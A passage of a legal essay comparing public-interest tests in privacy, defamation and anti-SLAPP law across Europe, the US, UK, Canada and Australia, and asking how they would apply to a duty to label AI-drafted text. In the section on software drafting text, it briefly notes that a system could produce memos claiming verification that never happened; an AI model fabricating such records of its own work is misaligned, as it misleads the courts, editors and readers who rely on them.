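The Grand Chamber found nothing in the content or form of the 2002 picture, which showed the couple in the middle of a street in winter, that was offensive enough to justify a ban. The quality of the article did not matter either. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had said that press freedom could not depend on how well a journalist wrote. The Grand Chamber listed circulation as another factor under this heading but did not weigh it in this case.

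The last criterion was how the photographer had taken the picture. The couple had not consented, and they described a climate of constant harassment. But the German judges found no evidence that the photographer had taken this picture secretly. The publisher had explained how it was taken, and the princess had not argued in the German courts that this explanation was inadequate. On this point, the couple's complaint was much weaker than the princess's complaint about the beach club.

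The Grand Chamber unanimously found that Germany had not breached Article 8. The couple had warned that magazines could now add a few sentences about a public event to any holiday picture and so "artificially generate information value". The judges replied that they could not rule on future publications, but noted that the German Constitutional Court would give no weight to an article that was merely a pretext for a photograph. The U.S. Supreme Court had dealt with the same worry in *Snyder* by looking for signs that the church's public message disguised a private attack.

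In both 2012 cases the Grand Chamber said it needed "strong reasons" to replace a national court's balancing with its own if that court had followed the criteria. O Fathaigh (2012), in *Grand Chamber seeks to clarify balancing of Article 10 and Article 8*, considers this the most significant part of *Axel Springer*. The dissenters in that case thought the majority had broken its own rule by acting as a "fourth instance", or another court of appeal, when the German judges had not been manifestly unreasonable.

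### A category or a scale

In the American cases, judges mainly ask whether speech addresses a matter of public concern. If it does, it receives strong protection even if it adds almost nothing to debate, as was the case with Westboro's signs. Judges at the European court in Strasbourg ask how much a publication contributes to debate and weigh that against the harm to the person. A negligible contribution would count against the publisher, although it would not necessarily decide the case.

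The two systems therefore tend to make different errors. American judges draw the category broadly and refuse to grade what is inside it, so they avoid having to say that one contribution is worth more than another, but people like Albert Snyder bear the harm. European judges can protect someone from serious intrusion by a trivial story, but they have to decide which stories are trivial. They sometimes do this openly, as Baroness Hale did in her ranking. A reader who cares more about fashion than politics might reasonably object to that ranking.

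In practice the two approaches overlap. *Connick* allows for degrees of public concern once an employee's speech has qualified. In *FilmOn*, California's highest court held that the state's law for dismissing suits aimed at silencing speech on public issues protects speech only if it contributes to public discussion of an issue. In 2012 the European judges were satisfied with a contribution "at least to some degree", which is not much more demanding than the American definition.

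### Deciding before publication

The American test is easier for an editor to apply in advance. The editor of the playing field article has to ask whether its subject matters to the community, who will read it, and whether it is really pursuing a private quarrel. A publisher knows its own audience and motives better than a court will. The category's boundaries are vague, but it is broad enough that an editor in doubt can often assume the article falls within it.

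Context is more awkward to weigh under a labelling duty. If a deployer's motives can change how a text is classified, two websites could publish identical text and only one would have to label it. Brennan's objection is stronger here than it was in Myers's case, because readers of both websites would have the same reason to want to know that AI wrote it.

An editor using the European criteria needs more information, much of it from outside the article. Before printing the sentence about the divorce, the editor would have to consider whether it helps to explain the vote, what the councillor has said publicly about the marriage, how the reporter learned of the divorce and how many people will read about it. The editor would then have to guess how a judge would weigh the answers, because the criteria have no fixed weights. Germany's government told the Grand Chamber that national courts needed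 a "corridor" of acceptable solutions. That suits judges, but an editor may be unable to work out a single correct answer.

Most of these criteria would not help decide whether a text needs an AI label. The councillor's earlier conduct and the reporter's methods matter because they affect how badly publication wrongs the councillor, whereas the label is meant to inform readers. Only the contribution to debate could apply, and because a text either has a label or does not, lawmakers would have to specify how large a contribution requires one.

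In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights criticised Germany's seclusion test partly because people could not easily tell in advance whether it protected them. The couple's next case gives little reason to think weighing is easier to predict. German judges had the 2004 judgment and full legal argument in front of them when they ruled on the three *Frau im Spiegel* pictures. The Hamburg Regional Court banned all three, the Hamburg Court of Appeal allowed all three, and the Federal Court of Justice banned two.

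## The view that the publisher's conduct matters more than the topic

Supporters of a third view want courts to apply a lenient test to the topic and a demanding one to how the publisher did the work. Almost any subject that affects people beyond those directly involved would pass the topic test, and the court would spend most of its time on what the publisher did to get the story right. Their reason is that a newspaper can't know how a judge will value its subject, but it does know whom it interviewed and whether it asked the accused for a reply.

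In the playing field case, the newspaper would show that its reporter had looked for a record of the loan, asked the buyer and the councillor about it, and printed their answers. It would not have to show how much the article added to public debate. The reporter does all of this before publication and can keep notes.

Judging publishers by their conduct also encourages them to put effort where it can prevent harm. A false report of a loan hurts the buyer just as much whether or not a judge considers local planning important, but a phone call to the buyer might stop the report from appearing. Judges also have plenty of practice deciding whether someone took reasonable care, and they can do it without ranking topics by importance.

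### From ten factors to reasonable belief

The old common law made publishers prove their statements true, so a newspaper that could not do so normally had to pay damages, however hard it had tried to check.

The House of Lords began to change this in *Reynolds v Times Newspapers Ltd* (1999). Albert Reynolds had resigned as prime minister of Ireland during a political crisis in 1994 and sued over a *Sunday Times* article about his conduct. The newspaper asked the judges to protect all political information, whatever the circumstances of its publication. They refused to let topic decide the case. According to 5RB's *Reynolds v Times Newspapers Ltd*, they thought such a rule would protect reputations too weakly, and they saw no principled reason to separate politics from other matters of public concern.

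In *Reynolds v Times Newspapers*, the House of Lords protected publications that the public had a right to know about, if the journalism was responsible. Lord Nicholls listed ten factors for deciding this and said the list was not complete. Most concerned the reporter's work, including the quality of the source, the steps taken to verify the story, and whether the article gave the gist of the claimant's side. The *Sunday Times* did badly on giving the claimant's side because it left out the explanation Reynolds gave to the Irish parliament.

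The regional newspaper group Newsquest, in guidance titled *Responsible journalism test*, recommended that its journalists use the list's ten points when writing and checking any news story. But judges applied the points so strictly that, according to Law Gazette's *Publish and be reasonable*, critics saw them as a series of high hurdles.

The Lords relaxed the test in *Jameel v Wall Street Journal Europe* (2006). The newspaper had suggested that Saudi authorities were monitoring certain bank accounts at the US government's request, in case someone used them to fund terrorism. It named the Abdul Latif Jameel Group among the account holders and published without waiting for the group's president, Mohammed Jameel, to comment. In *Jameel*, a summary for other lawyers, Oliphant (2006) reports that the Lords ruled this failure to wait was not enough by itself to defeat the defence. Lord Hoffmann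 looked at the thrust of the whole article, which, according to Press Gazette, he said was to inform the public about Saudi co-operation with the US Treasury.

The topic still had to meet a low bar. Baroness Hale, quoted by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, required "some real public interest" in having the information, which she distinguished from information that merely interests the public.

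Jameel won in the lower courts but lost in the Lords. He said afterwards that the judges had found it reasonable for the newspaper "to print something that was false", according to Newswatch's *Law lords give media shield against libel in landmark ruling* (2006). He added that he had only ever wanted to prove the allegations untrue. His complaint points to a drawback of the conduct view, which is that a careful publisher can defeat the claim of someone it has wronged, and that person may get neither damages nor a correction.

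*Flood v Times Newspapers* (2012) concerned a report in *The Times* that named a detective sergeant under police investigation for alleged corruption. The UK Supreme Court held that the original report was protected. The court said the defence required both a public interest in publishing the information and responsible conduct by the publisher, and that people outside the media could use it too.

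Parliament replaced the *Reynolds* defence with section 4 of the Defamation Act 2013, which requires that the statement concern a matter of public interest and that the publisher reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest. In judging that belief, courts must consider all the circumstances and make allowance for editorial judgement. The law firm Wiggin notes that Parliament deliberately left the ten *Reynolds* factors out of the section.

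The *Reynolds* factors soon returned in *Serafin v Malkiewicz* (2020). *Nowy Czas*, a Polish-language newspaper that sold about 5,000 copies, had made serious allegations about a man's charitable work and finances, and he sued. The Court of Appeal treated the factors as a checklist and rejected the section 4 defence. In the Supreme Court, Lord Wilson said the word "checklist" was best avoided, although 5RB reports that he accepted one or more of the factors might well be relevant to whether a belief was reasonable. He also thought it too strong to say that publishers must invite the claimant's comments. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the first judge had treated the claimant unfairly.

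Under Lord Wilson's warning against a checklist, courts focus on the decision to publish, but publishers are less certain about what they have to do. A checklist would be easier to follow, and a small newspaper might well prefer one. But publishers would then lose the defence for reasonable stories after skipping a step that would have made no difference, and could defend bad stories by showing that they had completed every step.

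### When the facts change after publication

A newspaper used to finish publishing an article on the day it printed it, but an online article reaches new readers every day. What was reasonable to believe on the first day may not be reasonable a year later. In the *Flood* case, *The Times* left its story online, unchanged, after learning that the police investigation had found no case against the sergeant. The trial judge held that the online version lost its protection from then on.

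*Banks v Cadwalladr* shows the same problem under section 4. In a 2019 TED talk, the journalist Carole Cadwalladr said that Arron Banks, who had funded a campaign for Brexit, had told lies about his relationship with the Russian government. Banks sued, and Cadwalladr did not try to prove at trial that the statement was true in the sense the court had given it, which involved foreign campaign funding. In 2022 the High Court found that she had reasonably believed the talk was in the public interest when she gave it. But in April 2020 the Electoral Commission had publicly accepted the result of a criminal investigation that found no evidence that Banks broke the law on campaign funding. The judge held that Cadwalladr's defence did not cover the talk's continued publication online after that point.

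The judge still dismissed the whole claim because she found that the later publication had not seriously harmed Banks's reputation. In 2023, the Court of Appeal disagreed about the harm, and Banks received £35,000 in damages.

The topic of the talk mattered to the public as much in May 2020 as it had in March, but the case for reasonable belief had weakened. A publisher that relies on its conduct therefore has to keep reviewing what it has already published. That is manageable for one talk, but a website that posts a thousand items a day would have 365,000 to review after a year.

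### Canada and Australia

The Supreme Court of Canada adopted a similar defence in *Grant v. Torstar* (2009), in a dispute much like the playing field case. Peter Grant, a businessman, wanted to build a private golf course beside a lake. The *Toronto Star* quoted a neighbour who said people thought the project was a done deal because of Grant's influence and his ties to Ontario's premier. A jury awarded Grant about C$1.5 million.

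The Supreme Court ordered a new trial and created a defence of responsible communication on matters of public interest. The publisher must have tried diligently to verify the allegation, given factors such as its seriousness, its urgency and whether the article reported the other side. The court defined public interest broadly, to include any subject in which some part of the community has a genuine interest, whether politics, science, art, religion or morality. The judge decides whether the subject qualifies, and the jury decides whether the publisher was diligent.

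Australia followed the English statute more closely. In 2021, New South Wales and most other states and territories introduced a public interest defence (section 29A of the Defamation Act 2005 in New South Wales). Its first full test was *Russell v Australian Broadcasting Corporation (No 3)* (2023), in the Federal Court of Australia. In October 2020 the ABC, the national broadcaster, reported the account of a US Marine who said he had heard a "pop" over the radio, and then voices saying that there were six prisoners, not seven. According to Mondaq's *First test of new public interest defence in defamation*, the ABC republished the account a year later with a claim that the Defence Department had "confirmed" an active criminal investigation into Heston Russell's platoon. The second article was prompted partly by the department's response to a freedom of information request, in which it refused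 to release documents because doing so could prejudice an investigation, a weaker statement than a confirmation.

Alleged war crimes are clearly a matter of public concern, and Justice Lee accepted that the journalists' suspicions were "not some irrational fancy". But he held that it was not objectively reasonable for them to believe that publishing was in the public interest, and he awarded Russell A$390,000 plus interest.

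The defence succeeded for the first time in *Al Muderis v Nine Network Australia Pty Limited (Trial Judgment)* (2025). Munjed Al Muderis was a celebrated surgeon who fitted amputees with implants anchored in the bone. *60 Minutes* and two newspapers reported that some patients had suffered after he played down the risks and gave them poor aftercare. Justice Abraham found "no real issue" about whether the topic was of public interest. She concentrated on the journalists' belief that flattering coverage of the surgeon had left the public with a critically incomplete picture, and found that belief reasonable.

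*How far does the public interest defence reach*, by the Australian law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, describes how the journalists worked. They spoke to about 76 sources, put the allegations to the surgeon before publication, reported the substance of his replies and left out allegations they could not support. The firm adds that an important topic does not give publishers more room for error, so these judges were not using the Strasbourg scale, on which a larger contribution to debate helps to justify publication.

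Nine would have won *Al Muderis* without the defence, because Justice Abraham also found that it had proved many of its allegations true and that the others did no further harm to the surgeon's reputation. The surgeon has appealed, and the Full Court must consider whose belief counts, how badly errors damage the defence, and whether the lead journalist should have disclosed a personal connection to a source. *Al Muderis v Nine Network Australia Pty Ltd (Costs)* (2026) records that the court had set aside ten days in June 2026 for the hearing. The Federal Court of Australia's list of appeal judgments, which runs to 8 July 2026, contains no decision in the case.

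### Diligence is hard to predict too

Judges still disagreed after the argument moved from the topic to the publisher's conduct. Two of the five Lords in *Reynolds* dissented, according to The Independent's *Law Report*. In *Flood*, the trial judge protected the original article, the Court of Appeal removed the protection and the Supreme Court restored it. The *Nowy Czas* journalists won on section 4 at trial and lost in the Court of Appeal, and the Supreme Court then told the next judge to ignore the Court of Appeal's reasoning. These are close cases, since easy ones rarely reach the highest court, but the German courts were about as consistent in ruling on Princess Caroline's holiday pictures.

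The topic also bears on the publisher's belief that publishing was in the public interest. According to Wotton Kearney's *Russell v Australian Broadcasting Corporation (No 3) [2023] FCA 1223*, Justice Lee said in *Russell* that section 29A uses "public interest" in two ways. The first is an objective question about whether the subject is an issue of public interest, and the second is a value judgement about whether publishing was in the public interest. A newspaper could therefore check the facts of the loan perfectly and still have to explain why readers should know about it.

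A conduct test does, however, let publishers act on their uncertainty, because an editor who doubts that a story has been checked well enough can call another source. Under a topic test, an editor who is unsure whether the subject qualifies can only guess or drop the story.

### Who can prove they were careful

Making another call to check a story costs money, and so does proving years later that someone made it. The *Al Muderis* hearing lasted 65 days, and Corrs Chambers Westgarth puts the reported legal costs at about A$19 million, although much of that was spent arguing about truth. The firm advises publishers to keep records of editorial meetings, legal reviews and their reasons for publishing or withholding material. A national broadcaster can do this routinely, but the editor of a newspaper with 5,000 readers may have checked just as carefully and have only their memory as evidence.

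In *Economou v de Freitas*, English judges did not hold a bereaved father who had contributed to press stories to the standards of a professional journalist. That helps people who speak publicly only occasionally, but a small publisher that produces news every week may still have to meet a standard set by organisations with lawyers.

A newsroom can also do poor work while its records make it look well run. The ABC had a written definition of public interest, binding editorial standards, an editor who approved each investigation and a legal department for difficult cases. But Justice Lee found that its investigations team had become highly defensive and had decided to "circle the wagons" against criticism of the first article. He learned this from the journalists' emails and their answers under cross-examination during a nine-day trial.

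### When software drafts the text

None of these cases involved AI-drafted text. If a reporter uses a language model to write a first draft and then checks every claim, a conduct test works much as before. The court can ask what the reporter checked, and it doesn't matter much whether software or a trainee wrote the draft.

The defence is harder to use if nobody reads the text before it is published. Section 4 requires that the defendant reasonably believed that publishing the particular statement was in the public interest. In both Australian cases, the judges looked for that belief among the journalists, as the people substantially responsible for the publication. The person who set up an automated news site may sincerely believe that summaries of council meetings are good for the town, but they have no belief about a sentence reporting a loan if they do not know the sentence exists.

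A court might still accept more general care. It could examine which documents the publisher gave the model, how often it tested the output for errors, and how quickly it corrected them. That standard might be reasonable for a site that turns official minutes into short summaries. It seems much less reasonable for accusations against named people, where *Reynolds* and its successors put great weight on verification and hearing the other side. A publisher that releases unchecked accusations is in much the same position as Dun & Bradstreet, which falsely reported a company's bankruptcy without checking with the company.

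Software also makes it easier to document compliance without complying. A system that writes an article can write a memo describing how someone verified it, and can do so for a thousand articles a day. Rules that accept proof of careful conduct, including the AI Act's exception for human review, therefore need evidence that is hard to produce without doing the work. The buyer's reply to a reporter's question would be good evidence, as would a draft showing which claims the editor removed and why.

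## The view that statutes should list the topics

The judges in the cases so far had to decide which subjects concern the public, usually years after publication. A legislature can settle much of this in advance by listing the subjects in a statute. An editor with an article about a council vote on local planning could then check whether council votes are on the list, without having to predict whether a judge will think local planning concerns the public.

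A list also takes some choices away from judges. Baroness Hale decided that political speech deserves more protection than details of a model's private life. If a statute names public health as a matter of public interest, a judge who thinks little of a health campaign has less room to treat it as a private matter. People who dislike the list can vote against the politicians who wrote it, an option they don't have with judges in London or Strasbourg.

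Legislatures can also correct a list as soon as they see a problem, while a court must wait for a suitable case to revise its own test. In *California § 425.17*, as published by Counsel Stack, the state's legislature found "a disturbing abuse" of its law against lawsuits that silence critics. It amended the law to exclude many claims over what businesses tell customers about their own or their competitors' products.

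The kind of lawsuit California wanted to stop is known as a SLAPP, short for strategic lawsuit against public participation. Anti-SLAPP laws let judges dismiss these suits early if the speech concerned a public issue, so legislatures have to give judges a way to tell which issues are public.

### California's list of settings

Justice Cuéllar's opinion in *FilmOn.com Inc. v. DoubleVerify Inc.* (2019) describes the typical SLAPP as a suit by a well-funded developer against people who have written letters or handed out flyers opposing a local project. The developer doesn't need to win, because the cost of defending the case may be enough to stop them from speaking out. A California legislative committee estimated that about a quarter of SLAPPs concerned development and zoning, and a fifth arose from complaints about public officials and employees.

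A defendant in California can respond with a special motion to strike. The defendant must first show that the claim arises from an act of free speech or petition in connection with a public issue. The judge then dismisses the claim unless the claimant establishes a probability of winning, a rule the state's highest court quoted in *Equilon Enterprises v. Consumer Cause, Inc.* (2002). The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes that courts normally hear the motion within 30 days, and that the two sides generally stop gathering evidence from each other until the judge rules. If the buyer of the playing field sued over the reported loan, the buyer might have to produce evidence against the story before seeing any of the reporter's notes.

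The statute lists four kinds of protected act:

- statements made before a legislative, executive or judicial proceeding
- statements in connection with an issue that a government body is considering or reviewing
- statements connected with an issue of public interest, if made in a public forum or another place that anyone can enter
- any other conduct in furtherance of free speech or petition, in connection with "a public issue or an issue of public interest"

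These are mostly settings, not topics. For the first two, a judge doesn't have to decide whether the subject matters to anyone. California's highest court held in 1999 that anything pending before an official body has some public significance simply because the proceeding is public, and called this a "bright-line" test. A resident who speaks against the sale at a council meeting therefore passes the first stage even if nobody else in town cares about the field.

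The third and fourth entries do depend on the subject, and the statute never defines "an issue of public interest". The fourth is a catch-all, and the *FilmOn* case arose under it.

### A confidential report on a public issue

DoubleVerify sold advertisers reports on websites where they might advertise, and its clients agreed to keep the reports confidential. Some reports put websites of FilmOn, an online entertainment company, in the categories "Adult Content" and "Copyright Infringement". FilmOn sued, saying that both descriptions were false and had driven advertisers away. DoubleVerify filed an anti-SLAPP motion and relied on the catch-all.

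It won in the lower courts. The Court of Appeal reasoned that the public cares about adult content and piracy, and it compared the reports to the film industry's age ratings. The judges thought that if a public rating is a matter of public interest, the same rating must still be one when a client reads it in private. In their view, only the content of a statement mattered, not its speaker or audience.

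California's highest court unanimously disagreed. Cuéllar observed that defendants "virtually always" manage to connect their speech, however weakly, to some abstract public issue. In two earlier cases, one court had to decide whether advertisements for a breast enlargement product were about herbal supplements in general, and another whether a defendant's allegations of plagiarism and falsified data in two scientific papers were about global warming. Both courts rejected the broader description by asking what the speech was really about. Cuéllar found that method unsatisfying because speech is rarely about a single issue.

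He replaced it with two steps, both in the first stage of the motion. The judge first looks at the content of the speech to identify the public issue it raises. The judge then uses the audience, speaker and purpose to determine what "functional relationship" the speech has with the public conversation about that issue.

DoubleVerify got past the first step because the court was willing to assume that adult content online was a public issue. It failed the second because its reports consisted of columns of web addresses, viewing figures and categories, which it sent to paying clients for their own business use. The reports resembled the confidential credit report in *Dun & Bradstreet* in this respect.

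Neither the profit motive nor the confidentiality was decisive on its own. Cuéllar contrasted DoubleVerify with a paid consultant who used public records to argue that a waste company overstated how much it recycled. The consultant's report was also commercial, but it concerned whether waste companies were meeting government standards, and it led a local sanitation board to change its contracts and policies.

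The court said it was asking only whether the speaker had taken part in a public discussion, not measuring the social value of the speech. Its test is therefore less demanding than the Strasbourg scale. But it provides much less of the notice that a list is supposed to give, because two companies could write identical reports and only the one that published its report might qualify. The court applied the test again in *Geiser v. Kuhns*, a case about a protest outside an executive's home.

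### Definitions without a list

Until 2020, New York had a narrower law that was easier to apply. It helped defendants only when the claimant had applied for or obtained a permit, zoning change or similar permission from a public body, and the claim related to the defendant's efforts to comment on or oppose it. Anyone could check whether the claimant had applied for a permit. But the law didn't help a newspaper sued by a celebrity with no application pending, and the legislature replaced it.

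The amended law covers statements in a public forum and other lawful acts of free speech if they are connected with an issue of public interest. This is close to California's third and fourth entries. New York added the broad definition that excludes purely private matters, but no list of topics. The amended law protects far more people, but they now have to argue about what is purely private, as the executive in *Zeitlin* did.

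Ontario's statute does not list topics either. Section 137.1 of the Courts of Justice Act, added in 2015, lets a defendant ask for dismissal if the claim arises from an expression that relates to a matter of public interest. Mondaq's *A Judicial SLAPP to the Drafters of Ontario's Anti-SLAPP Legislation* explains that the section defines "expression" as any communication, public or private. Confidentiality alone would therefore not have put DoubleVerify's reports outside the section.

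The leading case closely resembles a typical SLAPP. A company wanted to build a neighbourhood partly on a wetland in Sault Ste. Marie, and a group of residents opposed the plan. In *1704604 Ontario Ltd. v. Pointes Protection Association* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously stopped the company's lawsuit against the group. The court's summary, *Case in Brief* (2020), says the suit was meant to silence critics.

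Ontario's Court of Appeal had earlier explained how judges should identify a matter of public interest, in a passage that Riverview Legal's *S.L.A.P.P Lawsuits* quotes. Judges should consider the context of the expression but ignore its merits, its manner and the author's motive. If the expression relates to several matters, only one has to be of public interest. Under that approach, the whole playing field article would qualify, even if the divorce has nothing to do with the sale.

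Ontario's topic test can be easy because judges consider the value of the speech later, when they make the harder judgement. If the claimant shows that the claim has substantial merit and that the defendant has no valid defence, the judge must still weigh the harm the claimant suffered against the value of protecting the expression. The Supreme Court called this "fundamentally a public interest weighing exercise", in a passage Potts and Stoik quote in *The Weighing of Public Interest*.

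Even so, judges have found it hard to keep motive out of the topic test. Mondaq's *Defamatory statements against regulated professions may not attract public interest* describes a dispute between a lawyer, Sokoloff, and a company, Tru-Path. The first judge held that a private contract dispute did not become a matter of public interest merely by touching on legal ethics. He relied partly on Tru-Path's apparent motive, to embarrass Sokoloff. The Court of Appeal criticised him for considering motive but reached the same result without it.

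### Europe's five areas

The European Union came closest to writing a list of topics. Article 4 of its anti-SLAPP directive, as reprinted in LawPlayer's *Directive (EU) 2024/1069 Article 4*, defines a matter of public interest as one that affects the public so much that "the public may legitimately take an interest in it", in "areas such as" the five listed below. The examples come from the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of *Directive (EU) 2024/1069* (2024).

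| Area listed in Article 4 | Examples and limits in the recitals |
|---|---|
| Fundamental rights, public health, safety, the environment or the climate | Gender equality; unsafe products, but not a purely individual consumer dispute |
| Activities of a public figure, in the public or private sector | Not details of private life told only to satisfy curiosity |
| Matters before a legislative, executive or judicial body, or other official proceedings | An environmental licence for a mine |
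| Allegations of corruption, fraud or other crimes, or of related administrative offences | Money laundering; sexual harassment |
| Activities protecting the EU's founding values, including democratic processes | Giving the public information to fight disinformation |

The European Parliament wanted more detail in the article. Its draft, summarised by Parltrack, listed gender equality, media freedom, and consumer and labour rights under the first heading. In the final directive, these topics appear in the recitals, which help judges interpret the law but do not bind them in the way the articles do.

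A newspaper's lawyer could quickly see that the playing field article falls into three of the areas, because it reports a council decision, the conduct of a local politician and a loan that suggests corruption.

Every member state except Denmark, which has an opt-out, had to write the directive into national law by 7 May 2026. Seven of those 26 states had final laws by then, according to the country reports in van Houtert and Pasqua's *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (2026): Cyprus, France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia and Sweden. Agence Europe took a harsher view in *No EU Member State has met transposition deadline for Anti-SLAPP Directive*, which also reported a letter from six press law organisations that called the results "alarming and incomplete". The two accounts may differ because a state can pass a law on time and still leave out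 parts of the directive.

On 15 July the European Commission opened infringement proceedings against 14 states, including Germany, Italy and Spain, according to EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026). Spain had still not finished transposing the directive by 9 November, as El Plural reported in *La Directiva Europea anti-SLAPP que España no ha llegado a transponer* (2026). Austria's bill cleared a parliamentary committee only on 2 December, according to APA-OTS's *Paket gegen SLAPP-Klagen* (2026).

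The list of topics has caused less trouble than the rest of the directive. France's decree does not define public participation and refers judges to Article 4, as Granchet (2026) explains in *Transposition de la directive anti-SLAPP en droit français*. Governments have disagreed more about whether to cover purely domestic lawsuits, a choice the directive leaves to them. Austria's justice minister said that most cases are purely domestic. Italy's government in effect excluded such cases from its decree, which critics say leaves nine cases in ten without protection, according to OBCT's *SLAPP, il Governo recepisce la direttiva contro le azioni legali temerarie*.

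National laws also vary in how they define an abusive lawsuit, and the directive does not define a "manifestly unfounded" claim. Van Houtert and Pasqua, in *Challenges in the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (2026), warn that this could encourage claimants to seek out a favourable court. Courts in two countries could agree that the playing field article concerns the public and still disagree about whether to dismiss the buyer's claim early.

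### What a list can settle

Legislators have good reason to end their lists with open clauses, because they can't foresee every subject that will matter, and a person who raises an unlisted one may need protection most. The EU directive even covers matters of "future public interest", which become public only because somebody publishes them. But an open clause means that a publisher can't assume a subject is excluded just because it isn't listed.

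A topic's presence on the list does not always settle the question either. The mayor is a public figure, so a notice about the mayor's gardening prize seems to fall within Article 4's second area. A judge could reply that the prize does not affect the public enough for anyone to have a legitimate interest in it, but that reasoning relies on the general definition rather than the list. Under the directive's recitals, judges should also not protect people who spread fabricated allegations to damage someone's reputation, so the speaker's purpose matters even when the topic is listed.

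Supporters of lists can reply that most cases are not borderline. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press says that comment on controversial political, economic and social issues, even local ones, "would certainly qualify" in California. DoubleVerify concerned a catch-all, and its difficulties do not show that the listed settings work badly. This is fair, although many of the central cases, such as corruption on a town council, would be easy without a list.

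A list is more useful when it settles something people would otherwise dispute. The EU's recitals include products that break safety standards but exclude a customer's purely individual complaint. Under California's official-proceeding test, even a mundane subject such as an application to build a garden shed qualifies while the council is considering it, and an editor can confirm that by reading the agenda.

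A broad topic test can also work in anti-SLAPP laws because it is only the first step. In California, a claimant with good evidence can still win after the defendant has shown that the subject was public, and the EU's early dismissal applies only to manifestly unfounded claims. A labelling duty has no second step that examines the merits. The European Commission also uses a list of topics to explain which AI-generated text needs a label, and a loose connection to a listed topic could be enough to require one, unless the editorial exception applies.

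## The view that subject matter should not trigger legal duties

Under a statutory list, legislators rather than judges choose the topics. Supporters of the fifth view think nobody in government should choose them, because officials are often the subject of the speech they would be classifying. A council that sold a playing field would benefit if land sales were classified as a private commercial matter, and a government under attack over lead in the drinking water would benefit from any rule that made water harder to write about than other topics.

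Critics of topic-based duties also object that these duties burden speech on public affairs, to which American judges give extra protection. For example, a website might have to label an AI-generated report on the water supply but not AI-generated celebrity gossip. A label is a small burden, but a government could use the same principle to justify larger ones.

American broadcasting shows how much can depend on who holds such a power. The FCC renews a broadcaster's licence only if doing so serves the "public interest". The comparison is loose because this test applies to companies rather than topics. Stuart Minor Benjamin, in an article excerpted by the Journal of Free Speech Law (2026), writes that the agency made little use of its control over content from the Reagan administration to the Biden administration. In his account, any administration since Reagan's could have abandoned that restraint,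 but the second Trump administration has taken more interest in policing what broadcasters air than any other since Reagan's.

### Three years of libel by topic

The U.S. Supreme Court once tried making protection from libel suits depend mainly on topic. In 1963 Philadelphia police arrested George Rosenbloom, who distributed nudist magazines, and a local radio station reported that the police had seized obscene books. A jury later acquitted him. He sued the station's owner for libel, and another jury awarded him $750,000, which the trial judge reduced to $275,000.

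In *Rosenbloom v. Metromedia* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Rosenbloom's libel claim by five votes to three, without a majority opinion. Justice Brennan, writing for three justices, would have required proof of actual malice whenever a report concerned a matter of public or general interest, whether the claimant was famous or unknown. Justice Marshall, dissenting, warned that judges would have to decide which information is relevant to self-government.

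Three years later a majority agreed with Marshall. Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, had represented the family of a young man killed by a police officer. A magazine linked to the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, falsely said that Gertz was a "Leninist" and had helped to frame the officer. The topic was of public interest, so Brennan's approach would have required Gertz to prove actual malice. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), the Court rejected that approach by five votes to four. It would have required judges to decide which publications addressed matters of public interest, and the majority doubted "the wisdom of committing this task to the conscience of judges".

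The Court looked at the claimant instead of the subject matter. Public officials and public figures must prove actual malice because they have usually chosen a public role and can get their replies reported. A private person needs to prove only some fault, such as carelessness, to recover for actual losses. In the playing field case, the councillor would have to prove actual malice over a false statement about the vote, while the buyer would probably have an easier case, even though both appear in the same article on the same topic.

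The Supreme Court soon made subject matter relevant again. *Dun & Bradstreet* removed *Gertz*'s limits on damages for speech on private matters, and *Hepps* made the burden of proving falsity depend on whether the speech was of public concern. *Gertz* itself had already left some role for subject matter, because a person who joins a particular public controversy becomes a public figure only for that controversy, and a judge has to decide what the controversy is.

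A disagreement between two law professors shows how much depends on that exception. Steven Shiffrin complained that a celebrity chef would probably count as a public figure, while the chair of General Motors might not, although car companies have far more influence on government. Weinstein (2011), in *Participatory Democracy as the Basis of American Free Speech Doctrine*, replied that the chair would become a limited public figure if the statement concerned General Motors' role in government or any other matter of public concern. But a judge would then have to decide whether the statement's topic was a matter of public concern. *Gertz* reduced the number of cases in which judges had to classify topics, but it did not eliminate the task.

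### The professors' objections

Cynthia Estlund, a law professor, argued in *Speech on Matters of Public Concern* (1990) that judges who apply the test end up writing an official list of subjects fit for public discussion. *Connick* illustrates her concern. The majority saw questions about morale and a grievance committee as one employee's quarrel, yet people have fought political campaigns over how employers treat their staff.

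Robert Post argues in *The Constitutional Concept of Public Discourse* (1990) that citizens decide what counts as a public issue by debating it. A judge who rules that a subject is private therefore takes a side in a debate that the public is supposed to settle. Weinstein reports an example from C. Edwin Baker, another free speech scholar. Conversations at home in the 1960s and 1970s about sex, dating and housework helped to change public opinion, but a judge at the time could easily have called them purely private.

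Eugene Volokh objects to drawing the line at all. In *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy* (2000), he pointed out that people use facts about private individuals to decide whom to trust, so speech can be valuable to its listeners even when it is not about politics. In *The Trouble With "Public Discourse" as a Limitation on Free Speech Rights* (2011), he criticized the term "public discourse", which Post and Weinstein use for speech that deserves the strongest protection because democracy depends on it. Volokh noted that copyright law covers books on political, religious and moral subjects. Copying from such a book ought to count as public discourse, yet Weinstein leaves it out. Volokh argued that the label does not make the law any clearer if people cannot tell what it covers.

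Weinstein accepts that free speech rules should be clear, but replies that no legal category has perfectly clear boundaries. He also argues that judges weigh, or should weigh, the democratic value of a whole category of speech, such as threats or commercial advertising, against the harm it does, and apply the result to everything in that category rather than exclude speech case by case. Volokh would protect all speech unless it falls within a recognised exception. Weinstein answers that someone still has to choose the exceptions, and that Volokh's approach gives judges no stated method for doing so.

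Weinstein adds that the American approach is often predictable where it matters most. In *Hammond v. DPP* (2004), English judges upheld the punishment of an elderly preacher who had stood in a public square with a sign against homosexuality. Weinstein thinks almost any informed American would know that the preacher had a right to display it. He has a point about central cases, but the critics mostly worry about subjects that people have not yet recognised as public, and the preacher's case does not show that the American approach is predictable for those.

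However, Weinstein was defending extra protection for speech on public matters, not extra duties. A vague boundary does less harm when judges can read it broadly and protect more people. His central principle is that the state may not forbid someone to express a particular view on a public matter, and requiring a label does not forbid any view. He could therefore accept a labelling duty, but his theory gives no reason to want one that covers public affairs and exempts gossip.

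### Topic rules and compelled words

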